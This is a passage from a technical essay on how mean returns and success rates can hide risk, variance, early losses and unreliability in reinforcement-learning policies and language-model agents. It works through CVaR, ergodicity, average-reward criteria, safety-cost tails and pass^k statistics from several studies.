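$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_c\Big\{c + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(G - c,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

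For C and $\alpha = 0.1$, the best $c$ is 72, and the formula gives 72 − 20 = 52. If $c$ were the same for every policy, the formula would be an ordinary expected utility, but it violates independence because each policy has its own best $c$.

A designer can't always build caution into the reward itself. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider someone who prefers a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has a mean of 5.5. They ask whether a second Markov reward could have a return that is a concave function of the first reward's return. They prove that it can't when the discount factor is at least 0.5, because any two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order then have returns that differ only by a positive factor and a constant. This rules out the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities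 that economists usually use to model risk aversion. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward can't take into account.

The proof covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, what the agent has earned can be determined from the state, so a Markov reward can express any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward wouldn't work in another. They also require the reward to rank all policies correctly. For any deterministic policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal, but training rarely finds the optimum, so the ranking of suboptimal policies matters.

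The agent can get around the limit if its state includes past earnings. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the evaluator subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean, the agent does better to keep the total at 1 by choosing whichever reward it didn't receive first, which it can do only if it knows the first reward.

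When the state includes the running total, the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in $u(\text{total})$, and these rewards add up to $u(G)$ minus a constant. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that planning with this extra information can maximise any expected utility in undiscounted episodes of limited length. Without it, as they report from earlier work, planning can do so only for exponential utilities. An exponential turns sums into products, so past rewards multiply the value of every option by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. The result of Skalse and Abate is therefore a limit on rewards defined over the original states and does not refute expected utility theory.

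### Many independent episodes

The mean can also be justified without a theory of preference. If a policy with mean return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ plays $N$ independent episodes, the total return has a mean of $N\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. The average return per episode therefore has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$.

After 100 episodes, B has about a 37% chance of a lower total than a policy that returns 69 every time. After 10,000 episodes, the chance is only about 1.4%. An operator who cares about the total over many episodes can therefore choose by the mean, even when single episodes vary widely and the means are close. The returns only have to be amounts that the operator is content to add up, and needn't be utilities.

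But the total itself becomes more variable. The standard deviation of B's total rises from about 460 points after 100 episodes to about 4,600 after 10,000. Repetition doesn't protect an operator who can't survive a loss of a given size along the way, or people who experience only one episode. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, give the example of a self-driving car whose policy has a high average reward because half of its journeys are very fast, even though the other half end in a crash.

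Outcomes may also not be independent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of B in the same city, and all of them fail on the same 30% of days. The company's daily total is then either 100,000 or 0, so the average per robot gets closer to 70 over more days with independent weather, but not with more robots.

### When gains and losses carry over

Repetition can even make the mean less representative of a typical outcome when each result changes the stake for the next round. Suppose an agent starts with 100 points and stakes all its points on every toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies its total by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor is 1.05, so the expected total after $T$ rounds is $100 \times 1.05^T$. After two rounds, the four equally likely totals are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but only one of them is above 100.

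The law of large numbers does not apply to the total here, because the factors multiply. It does apply to the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If $W_T$ is the total after $T$ rounds,

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.6 = \ln\sqrt{0.9} \approx \ln 0.949 .$$

The typical total shrinks by about 5% a round while the expected total grows by 5%. After 100 rounds, the expected total is about 13,150 and the median about 0.5. The agent is ahead only if it has thrown at least 56 heads, which has a 14% chance of happening. After 1,000 rounds, the chance of being ahead is about 1 in 7,000.

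More than half of the expected total after 100 rounds comes from episodes with 71 or more heads, which occur about once in 62,000 episodes. An evaluator who plays a few thousand episodes will probably see none of them and so underestimate the mean.

The same coin is a good bet if the agent stakes a fresh 100 points in each round. The agent then gains 50 points or loses 40 each time, so its total gain over 1,000 rounds averages 5,000 points, with a standard deviation of about 1,420. In the original game, every loss reduces all later stakes.

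Baumann and colleagues tested a learning algorithm in this game, letting it choose what share of its points to stake. Staking 100% maximises the expected total, while staking 25% maximises the expected logarithm of the total and gives typical growth of about 0.6% a round. They trained a policy with PPO on the ordinary reward and ran it 100 times for 1,000 rounds. The median final total was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. A policy trained on changes in the logarithm of the total had a median of 5,645 and a mean of 15,883. The first policy actually has the higher mean, about 48,000 over a million further runs, but 100 runs were too few to show it. The exact figures vary between training runs, but Baumann and colleagues report that the direction of the result does not.

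None of this contradicts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A person whose utility is the logarithm of the final total maximises expected utility by staking 25%. Someone whose utility equals the final total is just as consistent in staking everything, but will almost certainly have next to nothing after many rounds. The dispute is over where the logarithm comes from. Economists usually use it to describe a person's attitude to risk, whereas Baumann and colleagues derive it from the way the total grows, and would use another function for a process that grows differently. When they tried an exponential formula common in risk-averse reinforcement learning, their agents staked nothing.

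In a later tutorial, Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if the long-run average along one trajectory equals the average over many trajectories at a single step. This equality can break when rewards multiply, when conditions change over time, or when the agent can't recover from a failure, such as the destruction of the delivery robot in the first section. The long-run reward per step exposes the robot's risky route but fails in the coin game, because it takes the expectation before the number of rounds goes to infinity. For an agent that stakes everything, the expected gain per round grows without limit.

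They also prove that the two averages agree in the long run when the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the policy eventually settles into one recurring set of states, whatever its starting point, without passing through them in a rigid cycle. Nobody knows how often practical systems fall outside this condition, because there is no principled measure of how non-ergodic the standard benchmarks are. The tutorial reviews three remedies, including a transformation learned from data, but they have so far worked only in simple test environments.

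### Choosing a policy and understanding it

The theorem applies to ranking fixed options whose outcome distributions are known. Predicting, repairing and supervising a policy are different tasks. Even if the returns are perfect utilities, a reader can't tell from a mean of 70 how the next episode will go, why the last one failed or whether a second attempt would help.

The two robots from the previous section, one that fails at random and one that fails only on wet floors, both have an expected utility of 70 if used every day. Suppose the operator can instead keep the robot indoors on wet days, which make up 30% of days, and that each of those days then has a utility of 50 because the deliveries arrive late. For the robot that fails at random, expected utility falls to 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64. For the robot that fails only on wet floors, it rises to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85. The operator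 still chooses by expected utility, but needs the mean for each floor condition to calculate it.

A mean utility is also useful only to the people whose utilities went into it. A hospital and a warehouse considering the same robot may have different pass marks. Each can apply its own to the return distribution, but neither can recover its answer from an average based on the other's. The designers' own utilities need checking too. Someone has to show them the distributions for guaranteed success at step 24 and a 42% chance of success at step 8, and ask whether they really consider the first no better than the second.

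## Averaging over the steps and episodes of one policy

An agent that earns 10 points a step for 100 steps and one that earns 1 point a step for 1,000 steps both have a return of 1,000 points, but the first has ten times the average reward per step. If a new episode starts whenever one ends, the first agent earns ten times as many points over the same number of steps. Its higher average brings no extra points if each agent gets only one episode.

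### Rewards per step

When episodes differ in length, "average reward per step" can mean either the average of the episodes' individual rates or total reward divided by total steps. Suppose a policy produces two kinds of episode equally often. Short episodes earn 1,000 points in 100 steps, and long ones earn 1,000 points in 1,000 steps. The mean of the two rates is 5.5 points per step, but total points divided by total steps is 2,000/1,100, or about 1.8, because ten out of every eleven steps belong to long episodes.

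In some tasks every policy has the same average reward per step. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step earns a point in one task and loses a point in the other, so the average per step is always 1 in the first and −1 in the second, and the return depends only on how long the episode lasts. A common programming error biases agents towards short or long episodes whatever the task. An agent that tends to stop early does well on the task with penalties and badly on the other, so a good score on just one of them is no evidence of learning.

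Time limits also affect the score. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley, the agent loses a point at each step. Patterson and colleagues recount that the original versions had no limit, and that one common type of agent took a few thousand steps on average to finish its first episode. A later version stops every episode after 200 steps.

A limit on episode length can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy leaves the valley in 100 steps in 90% of episodes and in 3,000 steps in the rest, while another always takes 120. At a reward of −1 per step, their mean returns without a limit are −390 and −120. With a limit of 200 steps, the first policy's mean rises to −110 and it ranks first, although it now fails to leave the valley in 10% of episodes. Counting the episodes that reached the limit would reveal these failures. *Anchor-and-Harvest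 Curriculum* (2026), which trains agents for the survival game Craftax, reports this count for its three trained policies: 85, 171 and 81 out of 10,240 test episodes each.

### Early losses in a long-run average

An average over an unlimited number of steps removes any loss that happens only once. Suppose an agent eventually earns $\rho$ points per step, but its early mistakes cost it $D$ points in total compared with that steady rate. Its average over the first $T$ steps is

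$$\frac{\rho T - D}{T} = \rho - \frac{D}{T} \;\longrightarrow\; \rho .$$

With $\rho = 4$ and $D = 1{,}000$, the average is 3 points per step after 1,000 steps and 3.99 after 100,000. A loss of a million points would also disappear from the average, but it would take longer. A loss changes the limit only if it affects all later rewards, as when a collision puts the delivery robot from the first section permanently out of service.

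*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) explains this through transient states, which a policy visits only a finite number of times on average before leaving them for good. Rewards in these states don't affect the long-run average, or gain, so policies that act very differently at the start can tie for the best gain.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives a minimal example. An agent can stay where it is forever with a reward of 0, or move once to another state and receive 0 from then on. The move itself gives a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in another. Staying and moving have a gain of zero in both versions, so an algorithm that optimises only the gain may miss the +1 or incur the −1. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), which deals with environments whose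 exact rules are uncertain, notes that policies that are optimal under average reward can perform arbitrarily badly in the early phase if their actions may depend on the whole history.

The gain doesn't distinguish between policies on tasks that end. Mathematicians often treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and that always gives a reward of 0. As Dewanto and Gallagher point out, every policy then has a gain of zero. In the ball room from the first section, a network that always finds the ball would have the same gain as one that never does.

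A second criterion, the bias, can break such ties. It is the expected sum of the differences between each reward and the gain, so the early loss of 1,000 points lowers it by 1,000. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argues that the gain alone is poorly suited to practical control because it makes a system's early behaviour irrelevant, and presents the bias as the correction. The discounted return contains both quantities:

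$$v_\gamma = \frac{\text{gain}}{1-\gamma} + \text{bias} + e(\gamma),$$

where $e(\gamma)$ shrinks to zero as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point of gain counts 100 times as much as a point of bias, and at $\gamma = 0.9999$ it counts 10,000 times as much. Discounting thus keeps early losses in the score, but with less and less relative weight as $\gamma$ rises.

Policies with equal gain can also have equal bias. Dewanto and Gallagher describe two such policies, which each collect 2 points in total before reaching a state that gives no reward. One collects more of its points on the first step, so it has the higher discounted return. A policy that is best for every discount factor from some value up to 1 is called Blackwell optimal. One always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, but it is hard to determine the discount factor needed to find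 it. In a second paper, *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021), Dewanto and Gallagher instead train a policy to maximise the gain first and then the bias.

### Losses during learning

An evaluation can also leave out early losses because of when it takes place. Most researchers interrupt training at intervals, freeze the policy and run it in fresh copies of the environment, usually without the random actions the agent takes to explore. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, contrast these test episodes with the online return, which counts every reward the agent receives while it is learning.

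Their example is an agent that learns to dose chemicals in a water treatment plant while running it. An exploratory dose may damage the plant, even if the frozen policy would never choose that dose. The damage lowers the online return but not the test scores. In their experiments with SAC and with DQN, another standard algorithm, test scores were higher and smoother than online returns. They describe the gap as fairly small, but expect a larger one where a single exploratory action can have serious consequences.

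The better measure depends on how people will use the agent. An engineer who trains a controller in simulation and then installs it unchanged can ignore what happened during training. If someone supervises a factory robot during its first weeks, it may be reasonable to count only the second half of learning. But if an agent learns in the plant itself, a high score from test episodes with learning turned off omits how badly it performed while it was learning.

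### Means that few episodes come close to

Even for a finished policy with episodes of a fixed length, the mean may be a score that the agent rarely gets. In an early demonstration, *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) trained three algorithms (A2C, ACKTR and PPO2) 10 times on each of five Atari games and had each trained network play 100 games.

On Q\*bert, A2C had a mean score of 2,425 with a standard error of 54. The small standard error means that the mean was estimated precisely, but scores near it were among the least frequent because the results formed two separate clusters. If the standard error refers to all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game's score was about 1,700 points.

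On Q\*bert, the same networks produced both clusters of scores. On Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters only when Clary and colleagues pooled the 10 networks. Someone who wanted a reliable Space Invaders player could choose a network from the better cluster, but choosing among the Q\*bert networks wouldn't remove the low scores. Q\*bert itself probably doesn't cause the two clusters, since ACKTR and PPO2 did not produce them on that game.

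A mean can also be uninformative when it is not a rare score. On Breakout, the mean was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, but the scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. The same calculation as before gives a standard deviation of about 100 points, almost half the mean.

This contrast grows with the number of test episodes. The first of the three Craftax policies in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* played 1,024 game worlds 10 times each and had a mean return of 46.9, with a standard error of 0.19. That standard error implies that the 10-episode averages have a standard deviation of about 6 points across worlds, and single episodes must vary at least as much.

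Variable scores also make it easy to overrate a policy. Suppose an evaluator tests ten candidates on ten episodes each, and all ten are copies of policy B, which returns 100 in 70% of episodes and 0 in the rest. There is a 99% chance that at least one will average 80 or more, although all ten have a true mean of 70. Clary and colleagues warn that choosing the highest score tends to favour networks with variable results, and recommend corrections such as testing the winner on new episodes.

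They also recommend publishing the distribution of scores for a few training runs. The extra episodes take far less computation than training more networks. Their results show that evaluators need to check whether scores form a single cluster around the mean. The study covers only five games and the algorithms' default settings, so it doesn't show how common two clusters are elsewhere.

### Subtracting the spread from the mean

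Flageat and colleagues propose a single score that includes the spread. It is the mean return over 256 test episodes minus the median absolute deviation (MAD) multiplied by $\alpha$, which the user chooses. They call the score a lower confidence bound, although it doesn't approach the mean as the number of episodes grows.

Flageat and colleagues compared SAC with evolution strategies (ES), a method that tries small random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those with higher returns. The table gives results for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with random noise in either the reward or the starting state. Each mean and MAD is the average of the middle half of 10 training runs. The standard deviations are calculated from another version of the score they report, which uses standard deviation instead of the MAD.

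| | SAC, reward noise | ES, reward noise | SAC, starting-state noise | ES, starting-state noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 8,116 | 5,234 | 7,269 | 5,306 |
| MAD | 78.3 | 0.34 | 1.70 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation | about 410 | about 47 | about 770 | about 52 |

The two algorithms have equal scores when $\alpha$ is the difference between their means divided by the difference between their MADs. With reward noise, this gives

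$$\alpha = \frac{8{,}116 - 5{,}234}{78.3 - 0.34} \approx 37 .$$

With starting-state noise it is 1,963/1.39, or about 1,400. Both values are approximate because the table holds aggregates over training runs. A user who sets $\alpha = 100$ would choose ES in the first case and SAC in the second, so a multiplier that adds a sensible amount of caution in one environment may add almost none in another.

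The MAD of SAC's returns is 46 times smaller with starting-state noise than with reward noise, but their standard deviation is nearly twice as large. If the score uses standard deviation, ES overtakes SAC at a multiplier of about 2.7 with starting-state noise and about 7.8 with reward noise.

The likely explanation is a small number of very bad episodes. With starting-state noise, SAC's median return was about 170 points higher than its mean, so low returns must be pulling the mean down. If one episode in 22 scored about 3,700 points below the others, the result would be roughly this gap and this standard deviation. The published aggregates aren't enough to confirm this pattern, and the low returns may be concentrated in some of the training runs. But half of the episodes can lie within 1.7 points of the median while others lie thousands of points away.

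The MAD is insensitive to outliers, which is a drawback when the outliers are failures. Policy B fails in 30% of episodes, but its MAD is zero, so its score is 70 for every $\alpha$. Flageat and colleagues mention the interquartile range, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, as a better guide to bad outcomes. It is 100 for B, but it would also be zero if B failed in fewer than 25% of episodes.

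A policy with a small spread can still perform badly. When Flageat and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the Ant policies, their R-ES method, which trains for consistent returns, had a MAD of 0.00 but a mean return of only 6. ES isn't always more consistent, either. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with noisy rewards, ES had a lower mean than the standard algorithm TD3 (2,349 compared with 3,217) and a larger MAD (184 compared with 141), so no value of $\alpha$ would rank it above TD3.

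### Different behaviour behind equal returns

Flageat and colleagues measured differences in behaviour that the return misses, such as the breakfast robot's changing routes. They recorded how much of each episode each foot of a walking robot spent on the ground, calculated the distance between these records for every pair of episodes, and took the MAD of the distances. In a second test, they compared the complete sequences of states. By that measure, the policies from ES and R-ES were less consistent than they appeared from their returns.

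The MAD of the distances has its own weakness, because it measures how much the distances vary rather than how large they are. Suppose the breakfast robot chooses at random each morning among three routes that are all equally different from one another. About two thirds of all pairs of mornings then have different routes, so the median distance is the distance between two different routes, and most pairs lie exactly at that median. The MAD is therefore zero, as it would be for a robot that never changed its route. The median distance would distinguish the two robots.

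### Safety costs

The choice of average matters when an episode also has a safety cost. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms meant to keep the mean cost per episode within a budget. In PointGoal1, a simulated robot must reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, violations add to its cost, and the budget is 25. Tetteh and Fleming ran each final policy for 100 episodes and calculated CVaR 0.1, the average cost of the worst ten. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is also within the budget.

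| Algorithm | Training runs | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR 0.1 | Share of all cost due to the worst ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |

CPO has by far the lowest mean cost and is the only algorithm within the budget on average. But its worst ten episodes have a mean cost of 139 (its CVaR 0.1), which ranks it fourth, behind three algorithms whose mean cost over all episodes is more than twice CPO's. Those ten episodes contribute 13.9 points to CPO's overall mean of 19, and the other 90 have a mean cost of less than 6.

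The table supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The other four algorithms exceed the budget even on the mean, so the mean alone is enough to show that they are unsafe. CPO meets the budget but hardly does the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best three. Its mean cost of 19 also comes from only three training runs, some of which may have exceeded a cost of 25.

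Another test, with a single training run, comes closer to showing a capable policy that is safe only on average. In PointGoal1 with only one hazard, a policy trained with OQ-SAC, the researchers' own method, had a mean return of 27.9 and stayed within the cost budget of 25 in 90 of 100 episodes. The other ten episodes had an average cost of 40.9. The mean cost over all 100 episodes was therefore at most 26.6. It was probably well below the budget, because it could exceed 25 only if nearly all of the 90 safe episodes came close to the limit.

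The number of safe episodes also doesn't show how far the others went over budget. In the same test with two hazards, 94 of the 100 episodes were within the budget, but CVaR 0.1 was 116.2, so the remaining six must have had an average cost of at least 177. The policy wasn't useful either, with a return of −0.4.

The training method helps to explain why these tails can persist. The algorithms with "Lagrangian" in their names maximise

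$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d),$$

where $J_R$ is the mean return, $J_C$ the mean cost, $d$ the budget and $\lambda$ a penalty weight that rises when the mean cost is too high. Two policies with the same mean return and mean cost have the same value in this formula, even if one spreads its cost evenly and the other concentrates it in a few episodes.

Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can't contribute more than the entire cost, so CVaR 0.1 is at most ten times the mean. In PointPush1, another navigation task, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR 0.1 of 76, close to the maximum of 80. If the true mean cost is 2.5 or less, CVaR 0.1 can't exceed 25, but that target is often stricter than necessary. In tests on two simulated walking and running robots, with one training run per setting, Tetteh and Fleming found policies with safe tails after training with mean-cost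 targets of 10 or 5.

In the locomotion tasks, the cost is the number of steps on which a robot exceeds a speed limit. OQ-SAC, which penalises the highest predicted costs, kept CVaR 0.1 within the budget in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. OQ-SAC was not always needed, since SAC-Lagrangian also had safe tails on two of the tasks. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had no violations in its test episodes and a mean return of 2,868.

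No method that Tetteh and Fleming compared had a safe tail on any of four navigation tasks with many hazards, and stronger penalties on PointGoal1 reduced the return without bringing the tail within the budget. They suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Such episodes were common in locomotion and rare in navigation. But every case of a controlled tail came from locomotion and every failure from navigation, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Most of the results also rest on three training runs, and each run's tail was estimated from only ten episodes.

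## Averaging over tasks and prompts

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model does a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers usually test such agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, each with a written prompt and an environment to act in. In the simplest case, an attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the score is the average over all attempts at all tasks. That average does not separate differences in difficulty between tasks from chance differences between attempts at the same task.

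### Two agents that average 50%

Suppose a specialist agent always solves half of the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other half. An erratic agent has a 50% chance of success on every task. Let $p(x)$ be an agent's chance of success on task $x$. If attempts are independent and every task has equal weight, then

$$\text{mean} = \mathbb{E}[p], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}[p^k], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}[(1-p)^k],$$

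with each expectation taken over tasks. As before, pass^k requires all $k$ attempts at a task to succeed, and pass@k requires at least one.

| | Specialist | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass^5 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| pass@5 | 0.5 | 0.969 |
| Variance within tasks, $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variance between tasks, $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ | 0.25 | 0 |

The outcome of a single attempt has a variance of 0.25 for both agents. By the law of total variance, all of it comes from differences between tasks for the specialist and from chance for the erratic agent. An operator who can recognise a success and try again would do better with the erratic agent. The specialist suits an operator who knows which half of the tasks it can solve and can give the rest to someone else.

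Every agent with a mean of 0.5 falls between these two. Because $p^k$ is a convex function of $p$, an agent with mean $\mu$ must satisfy

$$\mu^k \le \text{pass}^k \le \mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu \le \text{pass@}k \le 1-(1-\mu)^k .$$

With a mean of 0.9, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.9. With a mean of 0.99, the range narrows to 0.95–0.99. For $k = 2$, pass^2 equals $\mu^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p)$, and pass^2 and pass@2 add up to $2\mu$. So if two agents have the same mean, the one that repeats its successes more often gains less from a second try.

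The mean also depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the workload, the mean is 0.35. If the proportions are reversed, the mean is 0.65, although the agent hasn't changed.

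Evaluators have to estimate pass^k and pass@k from a limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds $C$ times in $N$ attempts at a task, the unbiased estimates for that task are

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

which evaluators then average over tasks. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded. For four successes in five attempts and $k = 3$, it is 4/10. The obvious shortcut, $(C/N)^k$, gives 0.51 and is too high on average. Raising the mean of the whole benchmark to the power $k$ makes a different mistake, since it treats every agent as an erratic one.

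### What repeated runs show

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded by scripts. The agent passed 19.3% of attempts, but it passed all five attempts on only 12 tasks (13.8%). On another 12 tasks it passed some attempts and failed others, so it passed at least once on 27.6% of tasks (pass@5). The totals imply that it passed about 40% of attempts in this second group.

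If the agent had had a 19.3% chance on each of the 87 tasks, pass^5 would have been about 0.03% and pass@5 about 66%. The agent was therefore much closer to the specialist than to the erratic agent. The benchmark's partial grades support this, since 78% of their variance lay between tasks (0.143, compared with 0.040 within tasks). Most tasks received nearly the same grade each time, with a median standard deviation of 0.007 across the five grades, compared with 0.350 for tasks that moved between pass, partial and fail.

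Five attempts give only a rough idea of how many tasks are unstable. In this experiment, results changed between pass, partial and fail on 25.3% of the tasks. At that rate, a random selection of 50 tasks would contain about 13 unstable ones. When Sediqin and colleagues ran the same agent five more times on 50 of the tasks, results changed on 23 of them (46%).

The balance was different in *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, presented 16 scenarios to an agent twice, once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one. They ran an agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of the 32 combinations. It passed the objective checks all five times on 15 combinations, never on one, and some of the time on the other 16. The counts for those 16 were three with one pass, five with two, four with three and four with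 four. Putting them into the unbiased formulas gives the following values:

| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^k | 0.725 | 0.597 | 0.531 | 0.494 | 0.469 |
| pass^k if all tasks were equally hard | 0.725 | 0.526 | 0.381 | 0.276 | 0.200 |
| pass@k | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.916 | 0.950 | 0.969 |
| pass@k if all tasks were equally hard | 0.725 | 0.924 | 0.979 | 0.994 | 0.998 |

By the same counts, about 64% of the variance of a single outcome lay within tasks, compared with 22% of the variance of the grades on Agents' Last Exam. Yet the benchmark's overall score varied little over the five runs, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. This score, called the "quality index", gives equal weight to the pass rate and each of five grades from a language model that reviews the agent's work. The variance within tasks implies that the pass rate over 32 combinations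 should vary by about 6 points from run to run, which moves the index by only about 1 point. An average can therefore be highly reproducible even when half of its tasks have unpredictable outcomes.

One half is probably higher than usual, because Podivilov and colleagues chose a middling model to expose variation. But stronger models vary too. Sediqin and colleagues also collected public results for five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line. They counted only the earliest of five runs as the recorded result, to mimic a test that was run once. Of the 180 recorded passes, 68 were on tasks that the same agent failed in at least one of the other four runs. The share was 13 of 47 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 of 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the submissions used different software around the models, which may explain part of the gap.

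Agents tended to do worse when they repeated tasks they had passed, and better when they repeated tasks they had failed. Chance would produce this pattern, because the tasks an agent passes in one run include some it passed by luck. On Agents' Last Exam the two effects almost completely cancelled in the overall average. One run is therefore a reasonable guide to the average, but its list of passed tasks overstates what the agent can do.

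Single runs can also misrank models. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. In simulated evaluations with one run per question, the models were ranked incorrectly 29.3% of the time. Many of these errors probably involved models with similar scores, since the top two were 1.9 points apart and the bottom two 1.5.

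### Reliability and capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents have become more dependable as their success rates have risen. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web searches and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times and calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions:

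- Consistency: how similar the outcomes, actions and costs are when an agent repeats a task.
- Robustness: how much of its success rate an agent keeps when testers rephrase the prompt, make tools fail or change data formats.
- Predictability: how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often an agent violates rules, such as making an unauthorised booking change, and how severe the violations are.

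Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. With exact success chances it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2p-1)^2\big] = 1 - 4\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)],$$

or one minus four times the variance within tasks. The specialist has a value of 1 and the erratic agent 0, although five runs per task would give the erratic agent about 0.2 on average. An agent that always fails also has a value of 1, so the measure is useful only beside the success rate. The *AgentLens* counts give 0.59.

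Overall reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues define as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over the 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models violated fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their success rates. Outcome consistency stayed modest, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The evidence comes from two benchmarks, with one agent program for each. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare catastrophic failures.

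They describe reliability as independent of capability, but this can't hold at very high success rates. Outcome consistency is at least $(2\mu - 1)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean success rate, so an agent with a mean of 0.95 must have a consistency of at least 0.81. At a mean of 0.75, the minimum is only 0.25. An agent can therefore improve a great deal at middling success rates without becoming more consistent, but it has to become consistent as its success rate approaches 100%.

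Averaging over tasks can also hide much of an agent's sensitivity to the wording of prompts. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each prompt, then divided the success rate on the paraphrases by the success rate on the original prompts, capping the ratio at 1. Models differed substantially on this ratio, and many did worse on paraphrases. But both success rates are averages over tasks, so if rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1.

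Other comparisons are mixed. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that diagnose failures in large software systems and reported that a stronger model mainly improved reliability. Their repeated runs cover two models, three runs each, on 90 cases. Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 changed its outcome between runs on fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than Claude Opus 5 did, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 varied more.

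Training can also raise the mean mostly by making an agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks, such as bookings and bank support. The mean success rate rose in all five areas, by between 4 and 14.5 percentage points. Their estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, but pass@5 showed no statistically significant change and pass@20 was almost the same. They conclude that training mainly improved performance on tasks the model could already solve sometimes. This fits the formulas. Raising the success chance on a task from 30% to 60% adds 30 points to the mean but less than 0.1 points to pass@20, which is already above 99.9% when the chance is 30%.

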